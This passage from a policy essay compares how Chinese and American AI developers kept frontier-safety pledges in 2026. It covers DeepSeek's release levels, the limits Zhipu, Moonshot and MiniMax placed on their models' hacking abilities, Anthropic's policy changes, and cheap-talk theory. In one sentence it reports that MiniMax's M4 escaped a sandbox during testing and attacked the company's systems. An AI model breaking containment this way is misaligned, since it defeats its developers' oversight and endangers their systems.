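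| L3 | At least equal to the best models in controlled channels | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, a written internal record, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release if the assessment finds the risk unacceptable, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee that approves L2 and L3 weights must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from teams such as management, security, law, policy, models and products. It may invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

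Suppose that on a test of dangerous chemistry the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be at L1 if it scored 55, L2 if it scored 70, and L3 if it scored 85. If another company then published the weights of a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model that scored 70 would drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

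There is a good argument for this policy. Once a stronger model is available to everyone, a weaker one adds little danger, since a criminal would download the stronger one. But the policy lets the least careful developer of open models set the standard for DeepSeek. If that developer publishes a model it should have kept private, that model becomes the new baseline. A weaker model can also add danger if it is cheaper to run or its safeguards are easier to remove.

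V4 Pro, DeepSeek's August flagship, is the first model to which the levels can be roughly applied. Concordia AI found it weaker than the strongest open-weight models in every area it tested, which would put it at L1 in all of them if DeepSeek used similar tests and compared it with the same models. The strictest parts of the new policy would therefore probably not have applied to it. They are meant for a model that DeepSeek hopes to build, and nobody knows yet how the committee will act once such a model exists.

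### How the policy compares with Seoul

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it wasn't obliged to publish these rules. It published them nearly 22 months after the deadline for companies that had signed. Its rules are more specific about open models than the Seoul text, which has no separate clause on them. The rule about testing without filters addresses the main problem with publishing weights, for which the Chinese industry pledge had asked only for "appropriate" measures.

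In other respects DeepSeek promises less than the Seoul commitments require. Its rule, as Yicai Global and TechNode describe it, stops only the release of a dangerous model, while the Seoul commitments also cover development. DeepSeek could still finish training the model, use it internally or build the next one with its help. Withholding release may be enough to prevent misuse for bioweapons, provided that nobody steals the weights, but it isn't enough to prevent loss of control, because a model that people can't reliably direct can do damage inside the company that made it.

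If a Seoul signatory's new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, as in the earlier example, the developer has to compare that ability with its own threshold, regardless of what its rivals have released. DeepSeek considers rivals' models early in its process. If a stronger open model is already available, the new one is on L1 and has to pass only the applicable safety assessment. That assessment might still stop it, but only models on the higher levels go through the extra analysis and the committee.

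The Seoul commitments also include some such comparisons. Under a literal reading of their definition of frontier AI, a signatory six months behind the frontier has no duties, whereas DeepSeek would at least have to test its model and find that it passed.

Only the red lines define how much danger is too much, because the three levels compare a model with its competitors. Seoul signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. The reports by TechNode, 刘 and Yicai Global all mention DeepSeek's red lines, but none gives an example of one. Outsiders can't judge whether a model has a "sufficient" margin below a red line unless they know where the line is.

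Outsiders would also have trouble checking the margin afterward. DeepSeek must keep a traceable written record before it publishes L3 weights, but the record is internal, so an American company couldn't use it to confirm that DeepSeek had followed its own rules. The record would help an investigator with access to the company, and it might make the committee's members more careful, since their reasons would be on file. Those members come largely from inside DeepSeek, including from the teams that build and sell the models.

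It is unclear which promise, if any, DeepSeek was keeping. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for such models names nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy does. The committee seems to follow China's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, under which organizations doing sensitive AI research should set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. So DeepSeek may have been preparing for regulators in Brussels and Beijing as much as honoring the 2024 pledge. If so, the credit belongs to the law, but the policy needn't be weaker, because a company that has to satisfy a regulator has a better reason to follow its rules than one that has only made a promise.

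DeepSeek's policy sets its strictest conditions at L3, which begins at the level of the best closed models, many of them American. If American developers paused improvements to their released models while DeepSeek carried on, DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner and face those conditions. The effect is limited, because the conditions apply to publishing weights and not to training, and DeepSeek could rewrite the policy if it became inconvenient. 刘 notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will stick to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

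## Has any Chinese developer held back a model or a capability for safety?

Between August and December 2026, three Chinese developers each limited the release of a new model after finding that it was good at hacking. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version. Alibaba also kept a strong model closed, though there is no sign that it did so for safety. DeepSeek has a detailed policy but has not yet applied it to a new model. No Chinese developer has publicly said that it slowed its AI development for safety reasons.

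### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

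Zhipu withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 from everyone but kept selling access to the model. Customers could use it through Zhipu's programming interface or a coding subscription that started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This let Zhipu keep some control over the model, which it acknowledged it would lose once it released the weights.

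Chinese developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights, so a two-week gap is not unusual. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has recorded several of these gaps on his blog. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, three days after subscribers got the model, and Moonshot took at least a week to publish those of Kimi K3 in July, both apparently for ordinary reasons. Safety concerns therefore lengthened Zhipu's gap by about 11 days, from three days to two weeks.

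It is also unclear what Zhipu changed during the delay. *GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, lists the same scores as at the launch: 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, and 54.4 percent on a test of attacking hardened software, where GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4. Zhipu may have copied the old scores, but the card gives no sign that Zhipu made the model worse at hacking before publishing it. In late September, Anthropic's security researchers reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of their trials, compared with 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2.

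Zhipu writes on the card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". It had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so it was probably surprised by how good the model became at exploiting them. The card doesn't mention any of the risk thresholds that Zhipu promised at Seoul, so a reader can't tell whether GLM-5.3 came close to one or whether Zhipu even had one for hacking.

Zhipu had a reasonable case for publishing the weights. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. A longer delay would have kept a useful tool from defenders as well as attackers.

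### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot permanently gave up some hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it launched the model on October 24, it said it had removed security-related data from the model's training, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). It promised to publish the weights by November 4.

Moonshot's reason was that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had signed neither pledge.

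Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how Moonshot measured the effect. Its researchers gave the model a short hint and both the source code and compiled program of software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0 percent.

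The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still succeeded on about nine-tenths of the tasks that the version without the safety measure could do. It also did better on these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the ability without reversing it. Maier rightly values the comparison anyway, because developers rarely publish results with and without a safety measure.

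The absolute danger of K3.1 Pro is harder to judge from Moonshot's own test. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the American and British governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 tasks from a public benchmark, and it never managed to run code of its choosing. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3.1 Pro is stronger than K3, but a score of 81 percent on Moonshot's tasks doesn't mean that it would do as well on someone else's.

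Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under Moonshot's principle, if American developers release models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can publish better ones too. If they stop, and no other developer releases a better one, Moonshot's limit stays where it is. Moonshot would then be holding back while American companies paused, which supporters of the competition argument say Chinese developers won't do. But the principle covers only hacking and only published weights, and Moonshot described it as an aim.

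### MiniMax's restricted M4

MiniMax restricted more than the other two. *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (MiniMax, November 20, 2026) describes a research model, MIM, that the company used to break several encryption and related schemes. With one method, MIM cut the memory needed for a calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. The schemes were mostly competition entries and research designs, not the standards that protect ordinary internet traffic.

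MiniMax has not released MIM's weights or sold access to the model, though qualified researchers can apply for access by email, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). MiniMax did publish the attack code, which lets other researchers check the results. The code also gives attackers the finished attacks, but not a way to find new ones.

MiniMax's new flagship, M4, followed in early December. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions". In tests and training, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It had also shown that it could escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and attack MiniMax's systems, which the company then strengthened.

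MiniMax hasn't yet published M4's weights either. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MiniMax M4* (2026), the company plans to publish them after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Meanwhile, it sells access to the public version.

MiniMax signed both sets of commitments, and its handling of M4 looks closer to what the Seoul text describes than Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3. MiniMax found a dangerous ability, reduced it for ordinary users, and made publication of the weights depend on further tests. If the evaluators find a problem and MiniMax misses its own target date, that will be stronger evidence of restraint than the original delay.

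### Alibaba's closed model

Alibaba is the weakest of the four cases. Thorbecke writes that the company added guardrails to its latest flagship model and "notably has kept the more powerful version closed", but she doesn't say why.

Alibaba's earlier decisions suggest that safety wasn't its main reason. In May it withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max, but in July it published those of the next version, Qwen 3.8 Max. If Alibaba had thought the older model too dangerous to publish, it would have needed some new safeguard before publishing the newer one. Willison cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who suspects that Alibaba published the newer model's weights in response to a speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source.

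### Signing and conduct

The table sets the cases beside the pledges.

| Developer and model | Pledges signed | What it withheld | From whom | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Both | Weights | Everyone | About two weeks | Time to test and strengthen safeguards against hacking |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Neither | Some hacking ability | All users | Permanently, for this model | Not to extend the frontier of hacking |
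| MiniMax, M4 | Both | Some hacking ability | All but approved Chinese institutions | No end date | Strong results in hacking and code-breaking |
| MiniMax, M4 | Both | Weights | Everyone | Until safety evaluations end | Evaluations unfinished |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Chinese pledge only | Weights of the stronger version | Everyone | Still closed on December 1 | None known |

Signing the Chinese pledge doesn't predict whether a company held something back. Three of the four developers that did so had signed it (75 percent), as had seven of the nine leading Chinese developers (78 percent). Moonshot, which didn't sign, made one of the most substantial cuts and published the best evidence for it.

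Signing the Seoul commitments matches the table slightly better. Zhipu and MiniMax, the only signatories among the nine, are both in it. But this could easily be chance, since a random four of the nine would include both one time in six.

Timing also suggests that the pledges didn't prompt these decisions. Zhipu had been bound by its Seoul promises for two years when it published GLM-5.2 after three days. Between June and August, its models became much better at hacking while its promises stayed the same. All three companies that restricted something because of a danger were worried about hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. Hacking had just made headlines, and it is the danger that most obviously threatens the developers themselves.

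### Other reasons to hold back

Money is an obvious alternative explanation. A developer is the only seller of access to its model until it publishes the weights, after which other companies can sell access too. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, seven providers were soon offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. MiniMax had particular reason to want to remain the only seller, because its shares had fallen 80 percent from their peak by July and it was trying to raise $2 billion (Shen, 2026, *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*).

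Revenue could explain Alibaba's closed model and part of the delays at Zhipu and MiniMax. It poorly explains what Moonshot did, because a model that is worse at hacking gives Moonshot nothing extra to sell. It also doesn't easily explain why MiniMax restricted M4 for paying customers.

The license for GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies whose group has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Zhipu before they can sell access to the model. Zhipu decides what the review covers. Because the rule applies even to giants with large security teams but exempts small, careless hosts, it looks more like a way to hold off big competitors than a protection against hackers.

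We could judge whether a company withheld a model's weights for safety or for revenue by watching when it releases them. A company protecting its sales would publish the weights once a rival's open model had taken its customers. If the concern was danger, the company would publish when it finished its tests, and would also restrict the dangerous capability in the version it sells.

Beijing's export controls are a more serious alternative. In early July, officials and Chinese AI companies discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, possibly including open ones, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry led the work and consulted Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. In mid-October, China proposed to ban the export of AI technology for generating malware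 and to restrict AI tools for finding security flaws.

These controls don't explain Zhipu's delay very well, unless Zhipu was waiting for permission. Zhipu knew in August that limits might be coming, but waiting two weeks and then publishing to the whole world does little to keep technology in China.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about a week after the October proposal, and the abilities it had cut were close to those on the government's list. But a week is too short to remove data from two stages of training and rerun those stages, so Moonshot must have decided earlier, though it could have heard during the summer what officials were considering.

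The export controls explain MiniMax's case best. MiniMax offers M4's restricted abilities only to domestic institutions. A rule against exporting hacking tools explains that limit, but safety alone doesn't, because a vetted laboratory in London is no more likely to misuse M4 than one in Shanghai. The rule explains the delay in releasing the weights less well, because MiniMax and DeepSeek had already received approval to deploy and open-source their models worldwide, according to The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Concordia AI (2026) summed up the new controls as "not the end of open weight". However, MiniMax launched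 M4 six weeks after the approval, so the approval may not have covered it.

If the final rules allow exports to vetted foreign researchers and MiniMax then offers them the full version, the reason for its domestic limit was probably legal. If MiniMax keeps ordinary Chinese users out even where no rule requires it, safety is the better explanation. Legal and safety reasons can also overlap, since the government justified the October proposal partly by the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. One contributor to DigiChina's forum found it unclear whether the earlier talk of controls came from worry about AI alignment or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

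The planned law on the life cycle of AI could have a similar effect. A company may adopt precautions early to avoid a rushed change later, or to persuade officials that it doesn't need stricter rules. But companies preparing for the same law would probably take similar measures, and so far their measures have differed. One has delayed releasing its weights, another has filtered its training data, and a third has offered two versions of its model. If their measures become more alike as a draft law takes shape, and weaken if the draft stalls, that would suggest legislation is the reason.

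Reputation is the easiest motive to satisfy. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, so a Chinese developer with American users had reason to look careful. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and MiniMax's list of broken ciphers shows what its researchers can do. Independent tests would help show whether Moonshot effectively removed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. If outsiders can restore it with a few days of retraining, the removal achieved little, although Moonshot may have done it in good faith.

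On this evidence, concern about misuse probably influenced Moonshot's and MiniMax's decisions. Zhipu may have been just as concerned, but it gave up too little for its conduct to show that.

### Tang Jie's case for openness

Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie argued against restricting advanced AI a month before the company delayed GLM-5.3's weights. In an internal memo reviewed by Bloomberg, he wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not belong to a select few. He thought safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

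Popa notes that the memo came just after reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to China's best open models. Zhipu's business depends partly on that access, so Tang had a commercial as well as a principled reason to defend openness.

The two-week delay is consistent with the memo. Zhipu let security partners examine the model first and then gave it to everyone, which is roughly what someone who believed in both openness and testing would do. But Tang's view makes it less likely that Zhipu would keep a dangerous model closed permanently, as its Seoul promise could require.

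Tang more recently called for international cooperation on self-improving AI, and said the aim was to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world". Releasing a model's weights doesn't help much with self-improving AI, because the model could do harm inside the company before anyone outside could inspect them.

His call for cooperation fits the weak form of the competition argument, which says that Chinese developers won't hold back alone but might together with American ones. He didn't offer to slow Zhipu down in the meantime, or say what Zhipu would give up in an agreement.

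### Limiting a release and slowing development

All four developers limited what other people could do with a model. None announced that it had postponed a training run, used less computing power or stopped using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic's training delay was small, but no Chinese developer is known to have made a similar one.

Developers also kept advancing these same models. Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months by expanding the last stage of training. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more computing power than K3 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Limited chip supply held MiniMax back, and its launch announcement, *MiniMax M4* (MiniMax, 2026), describes how its engineers got around the shortages of memory and computing power. The announcement also advertises M4's performance at recursive self-improvement.

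Researchers at MiniMax can also keep working with MIM, and those at Alibaba with its closed model, so withholding a model does not stop a Chinese developer from catching up with an American company that has paused.

A Chinese company that had postponed a whole training run for safety would probably have announced it to get the credit, since Zhipu publicized a delay of only two weeks and Moonshot publicized a loss of 9.5 percentage points on its own test. A company could still have slowed down without telling anyone. MiniMax, for instance, would have been reluctant to tell investors about a pause while it was trying to raise $2 billion.

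## Do American signatories keep the same promises better?

American signatories have done better than Chinese ones at publishing safety frameworks, but the largest of them have backed away from the promise to stop. Nine of the eleven American companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a framework, while none of the three Chinese signatories is known to have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

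The comparison matters because people who argue from competition often assume that the two countries differ. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei also assumes that American companies are more careful, since his first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects would run risks American companies try to prevent.

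A poor Chinese record can't by itself establish the strong form of the argument. Chinese and American companies all made their promises, and sometimes broke them, while their rivals were racing. If American companies behave no better under that pressure, the Chinese record is mainly evidence that competition leads companies to break promises. That would support only the weak form of the argument, that Chinese developers won't hold back alone.

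### The Seoul deadline

Nine days after the February 2025 deadline for frameworks, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It named Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral among them. At least three of the ten were American, because only seven of the 16 came from other countries. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

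METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025, nine of them American. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that, of the other two American signatories, Inflection AI had published nothing and IBM had only summarized its existing practices. Three of the six signatories outside America and China had published a framework. Mistral was one of the three that had not, so a missing framework isn't peculiar to China.

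Still, nine out of eleven is much better than none out of three, and the Chinese companies have had plenty of time since Paris to catch up. The Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu as having a framework in November 2025, but wrote in July 2026 that Zhipu had none.

xAI shows how little a published framework can be worth. It released a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version by May 10, but missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it launched Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in the draft. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. If a Chinese developer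 had done this, supporters of the competition argument would have had an excellent example.

### What the scoring studies found

American companies had made earlier promises to the White House, most of them in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies, nearly all American, had done about them by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point only where a company had published evidence. The average score was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

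This method can be too harsh, since a company may guard its weights well without describing how. It can also be too generous, as when fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no such products. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese test results also misses unpublished evidence. If Apple, which scored 13 percent, may have done more than it published, so may Alibaba.

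Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organization SaferAI, scored the wording of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and a company that copied its peers' best provision on every point would have scored only 54 percent.

No company scored above 50 percent on committing to pause development when safeguards fall short, a criterion close to the Seoul promise to stop. Meta would stop only if its model could "uniquely enable" a threat, so it might not have to stop if a rival had a similar model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

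The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and is the only one of these studies to grade Chinese companies. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence published by June 3, 2026 and some companies' answers to a survey, which Zhipu completed and xAI did not. The table gives the results of all three studies for selected companies.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Wording of framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practices, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
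|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Zhipu | Did not sign | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The leading American companies rank clearly above the Chinese ones on safety, but xAI ranks below both Zhipu and Alibaba. An American lead in AI could therefore mean a lead for a company with worse safety practices than Zhipu's.

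Some of the gap may reflect what the index measures. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warns that the index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because regulations already exist. But regulation also helped Chinese companies' ratings. In 2026 the reviewers thought the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The 2026 grades also came too early to count Tencent's system card, DeepSeek's release policy or Zhipu's delay.

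### Anthropic's two decisions

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists what it will do regardless of its rivals and separately makes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

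Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The main reason in the policy itself is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

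Anthropic makes the same competition argument, but about other developers in general rather than China. Several of its closest rivals are American, so its reasoning would apply even if China had no AI industry.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But its willingness to follow its strictest recommendations now depends on its competitors, a condition that isn't part of the Seoul promise to stop. One of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

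Other American developers have made similar changes. The reviewers found that OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to competitors and that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights and Moonshot's limit on hacking ability also depend on what rivals have released. So how cautious leading developers in both countries are depends partly on what the others do.

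Nine months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic did delay pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for its next model. Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January. He said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

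Anthropic's written promises were therefore a poor guide to its conduct. It dropped a commitment to pause before that commitment had ever required it to, then delayed a training run that it had no published duty to delay. DeepSeek has made no promise to halt training, but it might also halt training one day. However, a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and a rival deciding whether to slow down could not have counted on Anthropic's delay in advance.

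### What can make a promise stick

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. The United States and China both have ways to pressure a company that breaks its pledges, though many of them have little to do with catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. GovAI writes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Singer had expected the Chinese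 industry pledge to grow into binding rules, but so far the American frameworks have done so instead.

The federal government has a stronger tool in export controls. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic's public release of its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order didn't enforce any safety pledge, but it shows that the government can stop a release.

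American courts can make companies pay much more than SB 53 does. A jury found Meta liable for $375 million in a case over children's safety, and families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. These cases concern harm to individual users, so they give a company little direct reason to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Journalists and former employees can expose any kind of broken promise if the employees are free to talk. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after press reports revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and urges Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to set up and publicize whistleblower policies. Chinese employees would also have more trouble reaching the public, because officials can censor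 what they say.

Outside assessors often look for catastrophic risks, but developers control much of the assessors' access. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI acknowledged that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which is too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Anthropic's decision to give evaluators employee-like access should help with this problem.

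China's filing system gives its regulators more routine power over launches than American regulators have. According to Concordia AI, developers must give regulators access to a public chatbot before it launches, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. But the tests are mostly about content, and so is the developers' duty to report unlawful output to the authorities and retrain the model where necessary. The filing rules also apply only to services for the public, not to models that a company uses only internally.

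Pressure from Chinese ministries is harder to observe. CAICT's request for progress reports was weaker than a regulator's order would have been. The proposed export controls on hacking tools are more relevant to catastrophic misuse, but they would restrict foreigners' access rather than development in China.

A Chinese AI law could do more than voluntary pledges. The State Council listed one as "under preparation" in May 2024, but two months later an official in the legislature signaled that legislation would come gradually. In January 2025 the standards committee TC260 drafted a list of possible standards, including some on loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks. The government's recent plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI could make tests for these risks compulsory, but no text has appeared, so it is unclear whether they will.

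An American company that breaks a promise about catastrophic risk is currently more likely to be caught and punished than a Chinese one. This difference supports the competition argument better than the companies' records of keeping promises do. If Beijing added questions about nerve agents to its filing tests, however, it could enforce a safety promise more firmly than California can, because it could refuse the launch instead of fining the company afterward.

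### How Chinese media answer American restraint

OpenAI's analysts treated Zhipu's safety work as part of a sales campaign, and Chinese state media treat American calls for restraint in much the same way. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial within two days of its publication (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)).

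Later that week, Global Times' more detailed *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the American executives wanted to protect their market dominance, since their companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. An American skeptic could say much the same about Zhipu. The complaint about the American companies has some basis, since the Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct.

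Chinese critics can also cite Amodei's own words. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that his proposed measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly". The Chinese industry pledge contains no comparable statement about holding America back. But wanting to keep China behind doesn't prove Amodei's safety concerns are false, any more than Zhipu's wish for foreign customers proves that its concerns are.

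Some of the criticism would rule out any evidence of American restraint. Qi cites Chinese experts who believe that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who reject a moratorium both want to contain China. If both positions count as hostile, nothing an American company does about its own pace could count as restraint. Americans who dismiss every Chinese safety measure because the Party might have ordered it make the same mistake.

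In December, Ma quoted a Beijing researcher, Liu Wei, who praised Chinese developers' new limits on their models as a sign of responsibility. Liu also accused people who hype the risks of Chinese open models of exploiting security for zero-sum ends. Ma gave Amodei's position on a pause as the example, but didn't mention that Anthropic had announced its own training delay just over a week earlier. The White House and OpenAI had similarly left out the Chinese pledges when they warned about Chinese AI.

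## How much should a pledge, a published policy or a withheld model change the argument?

A pledge should change the competition argument very little, a published policy slightly more, and a model withheld at a real loss to its developer a good deal more. None of them should persuade someone who thinks America would gain more by racing while China holds back than by holding back too, because that person's view doesn't depend on what Chinese developers intend.

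### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nothing enforces it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

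Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and wants the public to believe the score is 0.1 higher than it is. In the standard version of the theory, the most the company can credibly say is whether the score is above or below 0.3. If it tried to be more precise, it would be tempted to exaggerate, and the public would know that. If it wants the public to overestimate the score by 0.25 or more, the public can't believe anything it says.

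How much a listener can learn from a message depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* describe the extremes. If both sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, but in a zero-sum contest the message conveys nothing. Notes from Columbia University give an example in which free statements work. A group hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, and each hunter privately knows how much of a burden hunting would be for him. The hunters vote first and go only if every vote is yes. The votes are believable because a hunter who means to stay at home gains nothing by voting yes.

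Chinese developers and the Americans who read their pledges both want to keep control of AI, but they differ over who should lead. The theory predicts vague promises when interests overlap only in part, and "realistic" baselines and "appropriate" measures are vague. The wording is therefore not a sign of unusual bad faith, but it limits what anyone can learn from the pledges.

### Costly signals

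A claim is easier to believe when lying would harm whoever makes it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make their claims more believable. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more types, installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Installment costs fall due later, as when a developer accepts continuing verification. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

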